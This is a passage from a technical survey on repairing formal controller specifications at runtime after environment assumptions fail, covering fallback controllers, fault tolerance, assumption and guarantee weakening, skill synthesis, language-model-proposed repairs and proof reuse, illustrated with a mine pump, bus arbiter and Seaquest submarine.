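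Engineers need evidence from outside the specification, such as a second methane sensor of a different type, to tell a misreading from a real change. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) addresses a simpler source of distortion, the software library through which a program receives its inputs. The library may change the format of the data before the monitor receives it, so the paper adds a second verification before deployment to show that alarms correspond to real violations. Engineers can do this for a library because its code determines exactly what happens to each input. For a perception network, they would also need an exact definition of which images show methane. Usually they can only estimate how often the network is wrong. A monitor that checks a neural certificate (a trained function whose properties imply safety) depends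 on the network's readings too.

### Pausing the agent

If the alarm is genuine, the system still has to act while a program searches for a new specification, which may take many rounds of synthesis. Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent's normal operation during the search because the guarantees may no longer hold and the old shield could lead directly to an accident.

A simulation of a mine can be paused while the software computes, but water keeps flowing into a real mine. At the heaviest inflow, the water rises from the high-water mark to its maximum in four steps. Leaving the pump idle during that time satisfies the methane guarantee but violates the high-water guarantee. Pausing therefore provides no guarantee without a default action that stays harmless until the repair is ready. A warehouse robot may have such an action, but an aircraft in flight does not.

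### Switching to a verified fallback

A fallback controller runs the system during the repair. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, build on the Simplex design, in which a simple verified controller can take over from a complex one. They first compute a recoverable region, a set of states that contains no violation and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. Being in this region is therefore an inductive invariant for the fallback.

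At each control cycle, the switching software predicts every state that the complex controller's next action could lead to. If all of them are in the region from which the fallback works, it lets the action through. Otherwise the fallback acts. The system therefore always stays in that region, whatever the complex controller proposes. The guarantee covers the whole specification for unlimited time, including goals with deadlines.

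Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on simplified models of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The car must stay on the road, and whenever it enters the outer tenth on either side, it must leave that strip within 2 time units. The fallback steers to the centre line, turns the car parallel to the road and stops. The complex controller in these tests was a conventional path follower, but the method treats it as a black box, so a neural network could replace it.

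Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and checking an action takes about 10 milliseconds. If an action would take the car out of the region, the software first tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from the new states too. Such a proof takes less than a second. If it succeeds, the region grows and the complex controller keeps driving the car. The software needed many of these proofs on the first lap, but the number later settled at around 40 per lap.

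Each proof can cover a smaller or larger neighbourhood of the new states. In a test of 15,000 control cycles that started without any region, the smallest neighbourhoods led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 interventions by the fallback. Neighbourhoods four times as wide led to 803 successful proofs and 268 interventions, because a proof about a larger set of states fails more often.

The software can also extend the fallback itself by searching for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region. This is much slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend running the search in a simulator before deployment.

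All of these proofs rely on a model of the car. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but if the model assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the fallback's proof fails along with the others. After an assumption fails, a fallback helps only if its proof does not use that assumption. In the mine, leaving the pump off satisfies the methane guarantee without any assumptions, but it gives up the guarantee about high water.

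The system must also be inside the fallback's region when the assumption fails, which can restrict its behavior long before any failure. In Georgescu and colleagues' second test case, the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine carries at most 64 units of oxygen, uses one per step under water, and climbs or dives 4 units of depth per step. The natural fallback is to surface. Surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps, so if oxygen use might double at any time, the submarine needs more than 46 units there. But diving to that depth uses 23 units, leaving at most 41. The submarine must therefore never go below a depth of 84 if this fallback is to keep working.

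The experiment was less severe than this worst case, because oxygen use doubled when 48 units were left. A submarine that dived with a full tank can be no deeper than 64 at that point, and it can surface with 16 units to spare.

### Tolerating a limited number of violations

Some assumptions fail only briefly, and engineers can synthesize a controller that keeps all its guarantees through such failures. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) calls a system k-resilient if it can recover from up to k faults, any number of times, provided that a short fault-free period follows each group. *DCSYNTH* (2017) describes a version with two parameters, k and b, which it credits to Ehlers and Topcu, and mentions a later adaptation called k-robustness. In the two-parameter version, the guarantees must hold as long as no more than k violations have occurred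 since the last b consecutive steps without a violation. With k = 2 and b = 5, the controller can tolerate thousands of violations over its lifetime, but its guarantees no longer have to hold if a third violation occurs before five consecutive steps have passed without one.

The specification determines how large k, the number of assumption violations a controller can tolerate, can be. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a robot on a grid must go to a marked region on request without hitting an obstacle, and the engineers assume that it moves as commanded. An automated analysis found that a controller could tolerate five violations of this assumption, a suspiciously high number that pointed to an error in the specification. After the engineers added a guarantee, the number fell to one, which they had expected because the marked region is one cell from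 the obstacle.

According to the same work, tolerance is most likely when a safety assumption serves only a liveness guarantee. Assumption 1 in the mine fits this description because the two pump rules do not depend on it, and if pumping occasionally takes longer than two steps, the water still clears later. By contrast, a single violation of Assumption 2, in which methane and high water coincide, forces the system to break a rule, so k is zero for every possible controller.

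*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) presents a method for computing controllers that withstand as many disturbances as possible, so engineers do not have to guess k or repeat the synthesis for different values. In their 2014 survey of assumptions, Bloem and colleagues describe a less ambitious option, which is to take a finished controller and add responses to violations wherever it can still meet its guarantees afterwards. Unlike a resilient controller, whose normal behaviour is designed to let it tolerate as many violations as possible, the extended controller is not designed to keep a margin during normal operation.

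When violated assumptions make it impossible to keep every guarantee, a controller can still limit the damage. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, synthesize controllers for which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions lead to only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. This rules out a pump controller that stops working for good after one coincidence, but the finite number of guarantee violations could still be very large. The 2014 survey also covers methods that minimize the worst-case ratio of guarantee violations to assumption violations. In the mine, a controller that leaves the pump off after each coincidence and otherwise follows the rules achieves a ratio of one to one.

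Tolerating brief misreadings is better than repairing the system in response to them, because tolerance leaves the specification unchanged. If a network misreads one image in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of another error within the next ten images is about 1%, so a controller with k = 1 and b = 10 would tolerate nearly all of them. Real errors tend to cluster, though, because conditions that cause them, such as fog, usually persist from one image to the next.

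A controller that tolerates k violations can handle a permanent change only temporarily, however large k is. Once the submarine's oxygen use has doubled permanently, every step under water violates the assumption, so the quiet steps never occur. The controller keeps its guarantees for k more steps, and the repair has to be ready by then.

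## Repairing the specification after an assumption fails

While a fallback controller keeps the system out of trouble, a program can look for a new specification. In their 2026 paper, Georgescu and colleagues define a repair by four conditions:

- The new assumptions admit the run that broke the old ones.
- The new assumptions are weaker than the old ones, so they still permit everything the old ones permitted.
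- The new guarantees are the same as the old ones or weaker.
- The new specification is realizable.

Deleting every assumption and guarantee meets all four conditions, so it formally counts as a repair. But the result is useless, because any controller satisfies an empty specification. The hard part is finding a repair that keeps as much of the original specification as possible.

### Deleting formulas

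The simplest algorithm only deletes. Georgescu and colleagues use it as a baseline:

1. Compare each assumption with the observed run, and delete the ones that the run breaks.
2. Ask a synthesis tool whether the remaining specification is realizable. If it is, stop.
3. If not, find every minimal conflict, meaning a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together, but that some controller could meet if any one of them were dropped.
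4. Choose a set of guarantees that contains at least one member of every conflict and nothing superfluous, and delete it.

Suppose guarantee A conflicts with B and also with C. Deleting A resolves both conflicts, and so does deleting both B and C. Both choices are minimal in the paper's sense, because restoring any deleted guarantee would bring back a conflict. The algorithm returns both, even though the second deletes twice as many guarantees.

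Step 3 depends on a tool that sometimes returns conflicts that are too large, as Georgescu and colleagues found. If the tool reports A, B and C when only A and B conflict, the algorithm may delete C and leave the real conflict in place. Realizability is therefore worth checking again at the end.

In the mine, methane and high water have just coincided, so step 1 deletes assumption 2. The two pump guarantees now conflict, and deleting either one resolves the conflict. Without guarantee 1 (pump after high water), synthesis produces a controller that never pumps. Without guarantee 2 (no pumping after methane), it produces one that always pumps. Each repair discards a rule that caused a problem only when the two signals coincided.

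### Weakening formulas

A finer repair changes a formula only where it fails. Georgescu and colleagues write every rule as "always, if P then Q" and define three operators that make such a rule weaker:

| Operator | Change to the rule | Example from the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent weakening | adds a condition to P | `G(highwater → X pump)` becomes `G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)` |
| Consequent weakening | adds an alternative to Q | `G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)` becomes `G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane ∨ ¬pump)` |
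| Conversion to response or justice | puts "eventually" in front of Q | `G(methane → X ¬pump)` becomes `G(methane → F X ¬pump)` |

The first operator's name is a little confusing because the operator strengthens the condition P but weakens the rule as a whole, which then applies less often. The third operator turns a rule without a condition, such as "always q", into "always eventually q". This replaces a safety property with a liveness property, so a monitor can no longer report a violation.

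A program still has to decide which operator to apply and where. Georgescu and colleagues use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that takes examples and a set of allowed rule forms and searches for logical rules that fit the examples. The learner works in a loop with a synthesis tool:

1. The learner takes the observed run as an example that the assumptions must admit, and proposes weaker versions of the broken assumptions.
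2. The synthesis tool tests whether some controller can still meet all the original guarantees. If so, the guarantees stay as they are.
3. If not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The program extracts from it a finite run in which the system breaks a guarantee.
4. The learner weakens the guarantees that this run breaks until the run no longer counts as a violation.
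5. The synthesis tool tests the result, and the program repeats steps 3 and 4 for every candidate that is still unrealizable.

The loop always ends, because there are finitely many different formulas to try and one option is to delete the guarantees altogether. The number of formulas can still be large, since even three true-or-false variables allow 256 different conditions on a single state and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different rules relating one state to the next.

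The loop is easy to follow by hand in the mine. Suppose the learner has dropped assumption 2. The counter-strategy is to raise both signals at once. If the pump is off at the next step, the run breaks guarantee 1, and the learner can repair that guarantee by adding "and there is no methane" to its condition. If the pump is on, the run breaks guarantee 2, and the learner can add "and the water is not high". Together with the two deletions, this gives four repairs:

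| Repair | Pump after both signals coincide | Rule for the pump otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Delete guarantee 1 | off | off after methane, free after high water |
| Delete guarantee 2 | on | on after high water, free after methane |
| Weaken guarantee 1 | off | both original rules |
| Weaken guarantee 2 | on | both original rules |

The choice of run in step 3 therefore decides whether the mine risks a flood or an explosion. In their 2025 work on shielding, Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1, because they judge pumping in methane to be the greater danger. The repaired rules are:

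```
Guarantee 1:   G( (highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump )
Guarantee 2:   G( methane → X ¬pump )
Assumption 1:  G( (Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater )
```

Whatever the two signals are, some pump setting now satisfies both guarantees, so the pump rules no longer depend on any assumption.

People supplied the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood. The 2026 paper shows this by renaming the three variables a, b and c, which leaves no reason in the formulas to prefer one weakening over the other. Its algorithm is meant to keep both in such cases and let somebody who knows the mine decide. Engineers could rank the guarantees beforehand, but Georgescu and colleagues doubt that this works for large industrial specifications, because they have many guarantees and the stakeholders may not know the details well enough to rank them.

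The shielding software also logs each repair. In the Seaquest test, the submarine's oxygen use doubles at 48 units. According to the log, the program deleted the assumption of a normal rate and found that the remaining specification was unrealizable. It then deleted two of the recurring goals for rescuing divers but kept the rule that oxygen must never run out. An operator can read the log to see which rescues the submarine no longer has to attempt.

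### One locked bus, several repairs

The choice of repair can matter a lot, as the shared data bus example shows. Two devices request access, and an arbiter grants it. A third party can lock the bus, which makes the variable "active" false.

```
Guarantee 1:  G( request1 → F grant1 )
Guarantee 2:  G( request2 → F grant2 )
Guarantee 3:  G( ¬active → (¬grant1 ∧ ¬grant2) )
Guarantee 4:  G( ¬grant1 ∨ ¬grant2 )
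Assumption:   G active
```

In the observed run, somebody locks the bus at the first step, when nobody has requested or received access. An earlier version of the learning loop, which Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues published in 2023, stops at the first realizable specification it finds. According to Georgescu and colleagues, this version deletes both the assumption and guarantee 3. The arbiter can still detect the lock, but its specification no longer mentions the lock, so the arbiter may grant access to a locked bus.

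The repair that assumes only that nobody locks the bus while somebody has access seems to cost nothing, because it keeps all four guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues write its assumption as:

```
G( (grant1 ∨ grant2) → active )
```

Evidence for this assumption is hard to find because the assumption is the contrapositive of guarantee 3. "If the bus is locked, nobody has access" and "if somebody has access, the bus is not locked" exclude the same runs, so the specification makes guarantee 3 conditional on itself.

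The observed step fits the assumption, since the bus was locked and nobody had access. But the arbiter reads the lock before it decides whether to grant access, so more locked steps without a grant would be evidence that the arbiter works correctly, not evidence about the person who locks the bus.

The assumption also doesn't help the arbiter serve any device. Suppose the bus is locked from the start and stays locked, and the first device keeps requesting access. If the arbiter never grants it, the assumption holds and guarantee 1 fails. If the arbiter grants access during the lock, it breaks guarantee 3 and the assumption at the same step. So the arbiter can satisfy the specification only by making the assumption false. Whether a synthesis tool accepts this depends on how it treats two violations in the same step, but no engineer would want the resulting controller.

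A real assumption about the environment would be that nobody locks the bus in the step after a grant. The hardware might have an interlock that ensures this, and an engineer could look up whether it does. This assumption still would not be enough, because a lock that never ends would leave the requests unanswered.

The repair that works is the assumption "always eventually active". With it, the arbiter waits until the bus is unlocked and then serves the two devices in turn, and all four guarantees hold. No observation can test this assumption, so it needs outside support, such as knowing that every lock expires after a set time. If the assumption is false, devices wait forever, but this is much better than ignoring the lock because the safety rules still hold and no device gets access to a locked bus.

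### Strongest or weakest assumptions

When several repairs keep the same guarantees, choosing between them requires another criterion. Georgescu and colleagues describe earlier work on choosing assumptions as preferring the weakest sufficient ones, because the controller then works in the widest range of environments. For repair, they instead propose preferring the strongest assumptions that still allow what happened.

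In this ordering, one repair is better than another if it has stronger guarantees and equal assumptions, stronger assumptions and equal guarantees, or stronger versions of both. If each repair has guarantees that the other lacks, neither is better. The algorithm can therefore merge all the repairs it finds by imposing all their assumptions at once, because adding an assumption never makes a realizable specification unrealizable.

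The reason for preferring strong assumptions is a danger that they call overgeneralization. One observation rarely determines which weaker assumption is true, and a program that makes a large leap may leap in the wrong direction. An abstract example in their appendix can be read as a story about a radio. The radio must transmit exactly when its main link is up or its backup link has been up for two steps in a row, and it must transmit again and again. The original assumption is that the main link is always up. One day the main link drops for a step while the backup is up. (The run printed in the appendix has both links down, which one of the proposed repairs would not admit, but the example works with the backup up.) Two weaker assumptions each save all the guarantees:

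- At every step, at least one link is up.
- The main link always eventually comes back.

Suppose the program adopts only the first of the two weaker assumptions, and later both links drop for a single step. The program has to weaken the assumption again, and the natural next candidate is "always eventually, at least one link is up". This is too weak to keep every guarantee, because the backup could come up at every other step and never for two steps in a row, and the radio would never transmit again. The program therefore has to give up a guarantee. If it had adopted both assumptions after the first failure, the second failure would have broken only one of them, and the other would have been enough to keep every guarantee.

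The example is sound, but the problem arises from repairing a specification that has already been repaired. A program that kept a list of everything it had observed could return to the original assumption and look for a weakening that admits both failures. It could then find "the main link always eventually comes back", whatever assumptions it had adopted in between. Georgescu and colleagues consider strengthening assumptions again as more data arrive, but reject this because the assumptions might become fitted to the current guarantees or need more data than a deployed system can collect. Restarting from the original specification avoids both problems but requires a longer search.

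Strong assumptions also have a drawback, as the paper's lift example shows. The original specification assumes that the three call buttons are never all lit at once. In the observed run, they are all lit while the lift is on the first floor. Deleting the assumption would fully repair the specification, since the lift can meet every guarantee without it. The learning algorithm instead keeps two weakened versions, which together allow all three buttons to be lit only when the lift is on the first floor and another input is off. Under the paper's ordering, this repair is better because it has the same guarantees and stronger assumptions.

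There seems to be little reason to choose this repair, since nothing about lifts suggests that people press all three buttons only when the lift is on the first floor. The next time they do so with the lift on the second floor, an assumption fails and the proof no longer applies, whereas the proof for the simpler repair would have covered that case. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* treats an assumption that the guarantees do not need as a sign of a possible mistake in the specification, and the guarantees need neither of the learned lift assumptions.

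The final repair for the bus has the same flaw. Besides the necessary assumption that the bus always eventually becomes active, it includes an unnecessary one, that nobody locks the bus while there are requests or grants. This second assumption comes from a single observed step. As soon as somebody locks the bus while a device is waiting, the arbiter needlessly loses the proof of its safety guarantees.

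So preferring strong assumptions makes sense for the assumptions that the guarantees rely on, because a hasty choice there can invalidate a guarantee later. For the other assumptions, the classical preference is better.

### What the search finds and what it costs

Georgescu and colleagues compared learning against deletion on five small specifications. The learning algorithm explores weakenings breadth-first and continues after its first success. It removes duplicates, keeps the weakenings that no other candidate beats, and merges them.

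| Case study | Unrealizable candidates | Realizable candidates | Left after applying the ordering | What deletion gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 | 21 | 11 | no guarantee |
| Traffic lights, two roads | 0 | 21 | 10 | no guarantee |
| Traffic light, one road | 9 | 3 | 2 | the road always eventually clears |
| Bus arbiter | 285 | 546 | 6 | no access while the bus is locked |
| Mine pump | 809 | 3,762 | 17 | one of the two pump guarantees |

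In each case, merging produced a single specification that ranked above every specification deletion had found. In the lift and two-road examples, however, deletion already kept all the guarantees, so the learned repair ranked higher only because it assumed more.

The one-road traffic light is the most convincing case. The original specification assumes that a waiting car drives off when the light is green, but in the observed run a car did not move while police were present. The learned repair assumes that cars drive off at green when no police are there, and that a car at a green light eventually leaves even if they are. These assumptions preserve the guarantee that the road always eventually clears, whereas deletion would have removed both the original assumption and the guarantee.

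The mine pump result looks even better at first. Georgescu and colleagues report that the learned repair keeps the original guarantees in full, which would make it better than all four repairs in the earlier table. That should be impossible if methane and high water can really coincide, since the two pump guarantees then conflict. The final specification, printed in the appendix, shows how the algorithm got around this:

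```
Assumption 2:   G( pump → (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) )
Guarantee 1:    G( highwater → X pump )
Guarantee 2a:   G( methane → (X ¬pump ∨ (X methane ∧ X highwater)) )
Guarantee 2b:   G( methane → F X ¬pump )
```

The methane guarantee now lets the pump run after a methane signal if both signals are present at the next step. Otherwise, the pump must be off. The new assumption 2 is that the signals never coincide while the pump is on, but no property of mines supports this. As with the bus, the controller moves after the environment, so it can see both signals and then decide whether the assumption holds.

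The specification passes the realizability test because the controller can win by running the pump in methane. If the controller leaves the pump off when both signals appear, the assumption holds and guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on at the next step. If the methane clears at that step, guarantee 2a requires the pump to be off, so the controller loses. It can avoid this only by switching the pump on as soon as both signals appear, which the exception in guarantee 2a permits. Doing so makes the assumption false, and the controller no longer has to meet the guarantees.

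The run that triggered the repair ends with both signals present and the pump off. The escape is no longer available from that state, so a controller built from this specification might violate its guarantees at the very next step. The simpler repair from 2025, which drops the requirement to run the pump when methane is present, works from that state and does not need the assumption.

The ordering is partly at fault. An assumption that mentions the system's own variables can be strong, admit the observed run and nominally preserve every guarantee, all because the system can break it. A filter could reject any assumption that the system can make false by its own move. Among the repairs discussed here, it would reject the final mine pump repair and the "free" bus repair, and keep "always eventually active".

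The search also takes a lot of computation. The mine pump has only three variables and a handful of formulas, but the algorithm examined 4,571 candidates. Of these, 3,762 were realizable, and only 1,218 of those differed in meaning. Georgescu and colleagues write that the search takes too long to use at runtime and that "it can only be used proactively in practical scenarios", by guessing which assumptions may fail and computing the repairs in advance. They hope better heuristics will change this, for example by choosing counter-strategies so that the search protects the most important guarantees first.

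The 2025 shielding system by Georgescu and colleagues runs a repair loop during operation, but it uses a simpler search that returns one repair, and it has run only in simulation. Even in this setting, they name the loop between the learner and the synthesis tool as a likely bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs.

### Giving a robot new skills

The repairs so far use only what the system could already do, but a robot can sometimes keep its guarantees by doing something new. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* describes a system that first weakens the broken assumption as little as possible. If no controller can then do the task, the system looks for additional skills.

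The weakening adds one exception to the broken rule, which records the exact values of all the variables before the violation, the robot's action, and the values afterwards. This rules out overgeneralization, but each violation loosens the rule very little. In the mine, the exception would permit methane and high water to coincide only after the same readings and pump setting as the first time. With three variables there are eight such starting points, so the alarm could go off eight times before the specification fully allowed the coincidence.

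A skill in this system is a symbolic description of a movement. It states where the robot and the objects it handles must be at the start, which positions they may pass through, and where they end up. To find a new skill, the program alters existing ones at random in two ways:

- It takes a movement that ends somewhere useful and changes its starting point to a state where the robot is stuck.
- It takes a movement from a state where the robot is stuck and changes its end point to a state from which the robot can finish the task.

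The program then tries leaving out each new skill in turn and discards those the task does not need. A motion planner searches for a way to carry out each remaining skill. If it cannot find one, the program rules out that skill and continues the search.

In a demonstration, a robot had to move a block out of the way before carrying a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The specification assumed that a stone would never move, but somebody put it where the block was supposed to go. The program took 0.4 seconds to weaken the assumption, 16 seconds to find a skill that puts the block in a different place, and 1.1 seconds to synthesize a new controller. Later, the cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to the assembly area, which the robot may not enter with an empty cup. No existing skill started from where the robot stood, so the program took 10.7 seconds to find two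 movements that returned the robot to the loading area.

Adding skills leaves the guarantees unchanged, which none of the mine pump repairs could legitimately do, but it adds assumptions to the specification. GR(1) treats the outcome of a skill as part of the environment's behavior, so each new skill adds the assumption that the movement ends where described. The proof then depends on the outcome of a movement the robot has never performed. The method also requires a machine that has other possible actions. A pump can only be on or off, so when both settings break a rule, the mine needs new equipment, such as a ventilation fan.

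### Letting a language model propose the repair

Random changes to skills become hopeless when there are many variables. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, replace the random search with a language model and keep the formal check. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, the model translates the meaning of the variables and the behavior of the current controller into English.
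2. After a violation, the model receives these descriptions, the task and the broken assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. A parser checks the format, and a GR(1) synthesis tool checks whether the task is realizable with the new skills.
4. If the check fails, a program analyses the counter-strategy and reports the reason in a sentence or two, and the model tries again, up to five times.

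The analysis in step 4 looks for two patterns. The first is a state in which the robot has no permitted move, which means that a skill breaks a safety rule, for example by taking the robot into a region occupied by a traffic cone. The report identifies the skill and the rule. The second is a loop in which the environment can trap the robot, which means that some recurring goal is unreachable. The report identifies that goal.

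Meng and colleagues tested the system on 12 violations in four simulated workplaces, with three runs per violation. They used o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, which found a valid repair in 35 of the 36 runs (97.22%). Without the reports from the formal analysis, the success rate fell to 72.22%. Without the English descriptions, it fell to 55.56%, even though the model could read the same information in symbolic form.

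In the factory from the cup demonstration, which has 37 variables, repairs with the language model took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for the random search. Translating the variables and the controller into English took another 82 seconds, but only once for the whole workplace. For a single violation in a small workplace, the language model therefore saves no computing time overall, although the repair after the violation is faster. In the larger workplaces, which have 64 to 79 variables, the random search never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds. When Meng and colleagues removed the limit for one violation, the search continued for more than five hours before running out of memory.

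A bad proposal from the language model wastes time but does not weaken the guarantee, because the synthesis tool rejects any set of skills that leaves the task unrealizable. However, the tool checks only symbolic descriptions, so it may well accept a movement through a gap too narrow for the robot. A motion planner therefore still has to test each skill. A delay of 92 seconds is acceptable only where the system can safely wait, as a robot holding a cup can.

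## Checking which proofs survive the repair

A repair produces a new specification, but the running controller has been proved correct only against the old one. Synthesizing a new controller gives a new proof, but it takes computing time and requires switching controllers while the system runs. Sometimes the old proof still applies, in whole or in part. To check this, engineers need to know which formulas the repair strengthened or weakened and which assumptions the proof used.

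### When a proof carries over

The offline proof is an implication from the assumptions to the guarantees, and a change to either side has these effects:

| Change to the specification | Old controller's proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger assumptions | still valid | The proof already covers every environment that remains. |
| Weaker guarantees | still valid | Every run that meets the old guarantees meets the new ones. |
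| Weaker assumptions | not enough | The environment may now do things the proof never considered. |
| Stronger guarantees | not enough | The controller may break a rule it did not have before. |

A repair after a violation always weakens the assumptions, because the old ones exclude what has just happened. It often weakens the guarantees too, which makes them easier for the controller to meet. When both become weaker, the table does not show whether the proof survives.

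The table also treats the proof as a single block, but most proofs consist of smaller arguments that each use only some of the assumptions. An argument that never used the broken assumption is as valid after the repair as it was before.

### Recording which assumptions a proof used

Four properties of the short pump controller from the mine are easy to prove, using at most assumption 1 (two steps of pumping bring the water below the mark) and assumption 2 (methane and high water never coincide):

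| Property | Assumptions used | After the loss of assumption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is off one step after methane. | none | still proved |
| The pump is on one step after high water. | 2 | proof lost |
| The pump is on one step after high water without methane. | none | still proved |
| High water lasts at most three steps. | 1 and 2 | proof lost |

The two surviving properties are the pump rules of the simpler repaired specification, which requires pumping after high water only when there is no methane. This controller therefore satisfies the repaired specification without change.

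Software can keep such a record automatically. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, attach a switch to each part of a model. To prove a safety property, a model checker uses a solver to search for a step that breaks the invariant. If no such step exists, the solver reports a set of switches that were enough to rule it out. The proof depends only on the parts with those switches, so engineers can change the other parts without invalidating it.

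In their example, a program applies a function f to its input and adds the absolute value of the result to a running total. The total depends on f, but the proof that it never becomes negative does not. An analysis that only traced which values feed into which would still have listed f as a dependency of the proof.

Ghassabani and colleagues tested this on 476 models. With the solver Z3, keeping the record added 17% to the proof time on average. The recorded sets were about 21% larger than sets from which nothing more could be removed, but finding those smaller sets took more than thirty times as long as the proof itself.

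A record of this kind can show that a proof has survived, but not that a property has failed. Suppose a and b both start out true, one rule keeps a true, and another keeps b true. Either rule alone is enough to prove that "a or b" is always true. If the recorded proof used the rule for a and that rule breaks, the proof fails, but the property still holds because the other rule keeps b true.

In a large proof, a broken assumption can also undermine results that depend on it only through other lemmas. Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, keep definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs in a dependency graph. After a change, their checker checks the changed items and everything that depends on them, always checking premises before conclusions. They prove that every result it keeps is valid under the new assumptions, as long as the graph has no cycles and records every dependency.

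Recording every dependency is hard for a deployed system. The pump proofs also rely on the threshold for high water and on the code that turns sensor readings into true-or-false variables. If the graph omits these, someone can change them and it will still list the old proofs as valid.

Ding and Shang built their method for designing AI chips and the software that runs on them. On a chain of five design steps, reuse cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster. When an AI agent edited an existing program instead of adding steps to it, checking was only 1.25 times faster. A runtime repair changes an assumption that many results may depend on, so the speedup is probably closer to 1.25.

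Dividing the proof more finely can help. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) splits an invariant into lemmas and, for each lemma and action, creates a separate obligation to prove that the action preserves the lemma. Each obligation has a list of the other lemmas it relies on. If a repair changes how one action behaves, engineers can start with the obligations for that action and look beyond them only if one fails.

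### What the soundness theorem promises

The 2025 shielding system by Georgescu and colleagues comes with a theorem about the repairs it makes. Its four clauses closely match the conditions in the 2026 definition of a repair. With A and G for the old assumptions and guarantees, and A′ and G′ for the repaired ones, they are:

```
(i)    the violating run satisfies A′
(ii)   the specification A′ → G′ is realizable
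(iii)  every run that satisfies A satisfies A′
(iv)   every run that satisfies G satisfies G′
```

Clause (i) prevents the monitor from raising another alarm over the same events, but it is not evidence that the environment will satisfy A′ from now on.

Clause (ii) guarantees that a suitable controller exists, but the old controller may not be suitable. The clause also doesn't establish whether the system can still win from its current state, because the GR(1) test, as described in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021), covers only the environment's initial choices.

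Clause (iii) means the new controller's proof also covers the environment the engineers originally expected. If methane and high water never coincide again, the engineers don't have to undo the repair for the proof to hold.

A valid proof of the new guarantees may still establish less than the old proof did, even in an environment that has returned to normal. The repaired mine specification avoids this loss. It requires pumping after high water without methane, so whenever the two signals do not coincide, it requires exactly what the original rule did. A repair that deleted the rule would also satisfy the theorem, but its controller could leave the pump off forever. Engineers can test for this loss by checking whether A and G′ together imply G.

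Under clause (iv), every run that met the old guarantees also meets the new ones. If the new guarantees are strictly weaker, some runs that meet them would not have met the old ones. Suppose the engineers used the old pump rules to show that high water never lasts more than three steps, and a flood-safety report relies on that result. The new rules allow the water to stay high for as long as there is methane, so the report can no longer rely on that result, even though all four clauses hold.

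If a new controller replaces the old one, a property proved earlier survives only if the new assumptions and guarantees together imply it. This also applies to properties that nobody wrote into the specification. For example, the short pump controller saves electricity by never pumping while the water is low. Neither the old nor the new rules require this, so a newly synthesized controller may pump when the water is low.

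Georgescu and colleagues only sketch the proof, which relies on earlier results about the learning procedure and the synthesis tool. But a system doesn't have to assume the learner is correct, because a program can check each finished repair. It can evaluate A′ on the recorded run and use the synthesis tool to check realizability. For step rules, it can use a solver to search for a pair of neighbouring states that the old rules permit and the new ones forbid. If no such pair exists, the new rules are weaker or equivalent.

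### A safety proof: the submarine's oxygen

The submarine in Seaquest climbs or dives 4 units per step, or stays level, and the original specification assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen. Climbing from depth d takes d/4 steps, so a submarine that must not run out of oxygen before it surfaces has this invariant:

```
oxygen ≥ depth / 4
```

The proof has three parts:

- **Start.** The submarine begins at the surface, where the depth is 0 and the condition holds with any amount of oxygen.
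- **Steps.** Climbing lowers both sides by 1. The controller permits staying level only if the submarine has at least one unit more than the invariant requires, and diving only if it has at least two more.
- **Conclusion.** Under water the depth is at least 4, so there is always at least one unit of oxygen left.

Only the part about steps uses the rate of oxygen consumption, and it requires only that oxygen falls by *at most* one unit. If engineers record "at most one" and "at least one" as separate assumptions, they can see that the proof still holds if the submarine starts to use less oxygen.

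In the experiment, oxygen consumption doubles. A submarine at depth 40 with 10 units of oxygen satisfies the old invariant, since 40/4 is 10. After one upward step at the fast rate, it is at depth 36 with 8 units left and 9 steps to go, so the invariant fails even though the submarine made the best possible move.

To derive a new invariant, the engineer reserves two units for each of the d/4 steps to the surface:

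```
oxygen ≥ depth / 2
```

Climbing at the fast rate now lowers both sides by 2, so the condition still holds. It also holds if consumption returns to one unit per step, because the left side then falls by less than the right. Staying level requires two units more than the invariant does, and diving requires four more. The start and conclusion of the proof need only the same simple arithmetic.

The 23 depths below the surface and 65 possible oxygen levels make 1,495 combinations. The old invariant admits 1,219 of them and the new one admits 943. The difference is 276 states that are safe under the old invariant but from which the submarine can no longer surface if the fast rate applies. In Georgescu and colleagues' tests, the shield built for the normal rate failed in every evaluation episode, and the repaired shield failed in none.

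The same arithmetic explains which rescue goals the repair had to delete. Divers appear at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92, and the specification assumes that the fast rate never ends once it starts. At that rate, a full tank of 64 units lasts 32 steps. The round trip takes 22 steps to depth 44, 34 to depth 68 and 46 to depth 92. The submarine can therefore still reach the two upper depths and return, and the repair log shows that the program deleted the goals for the two lower ones.

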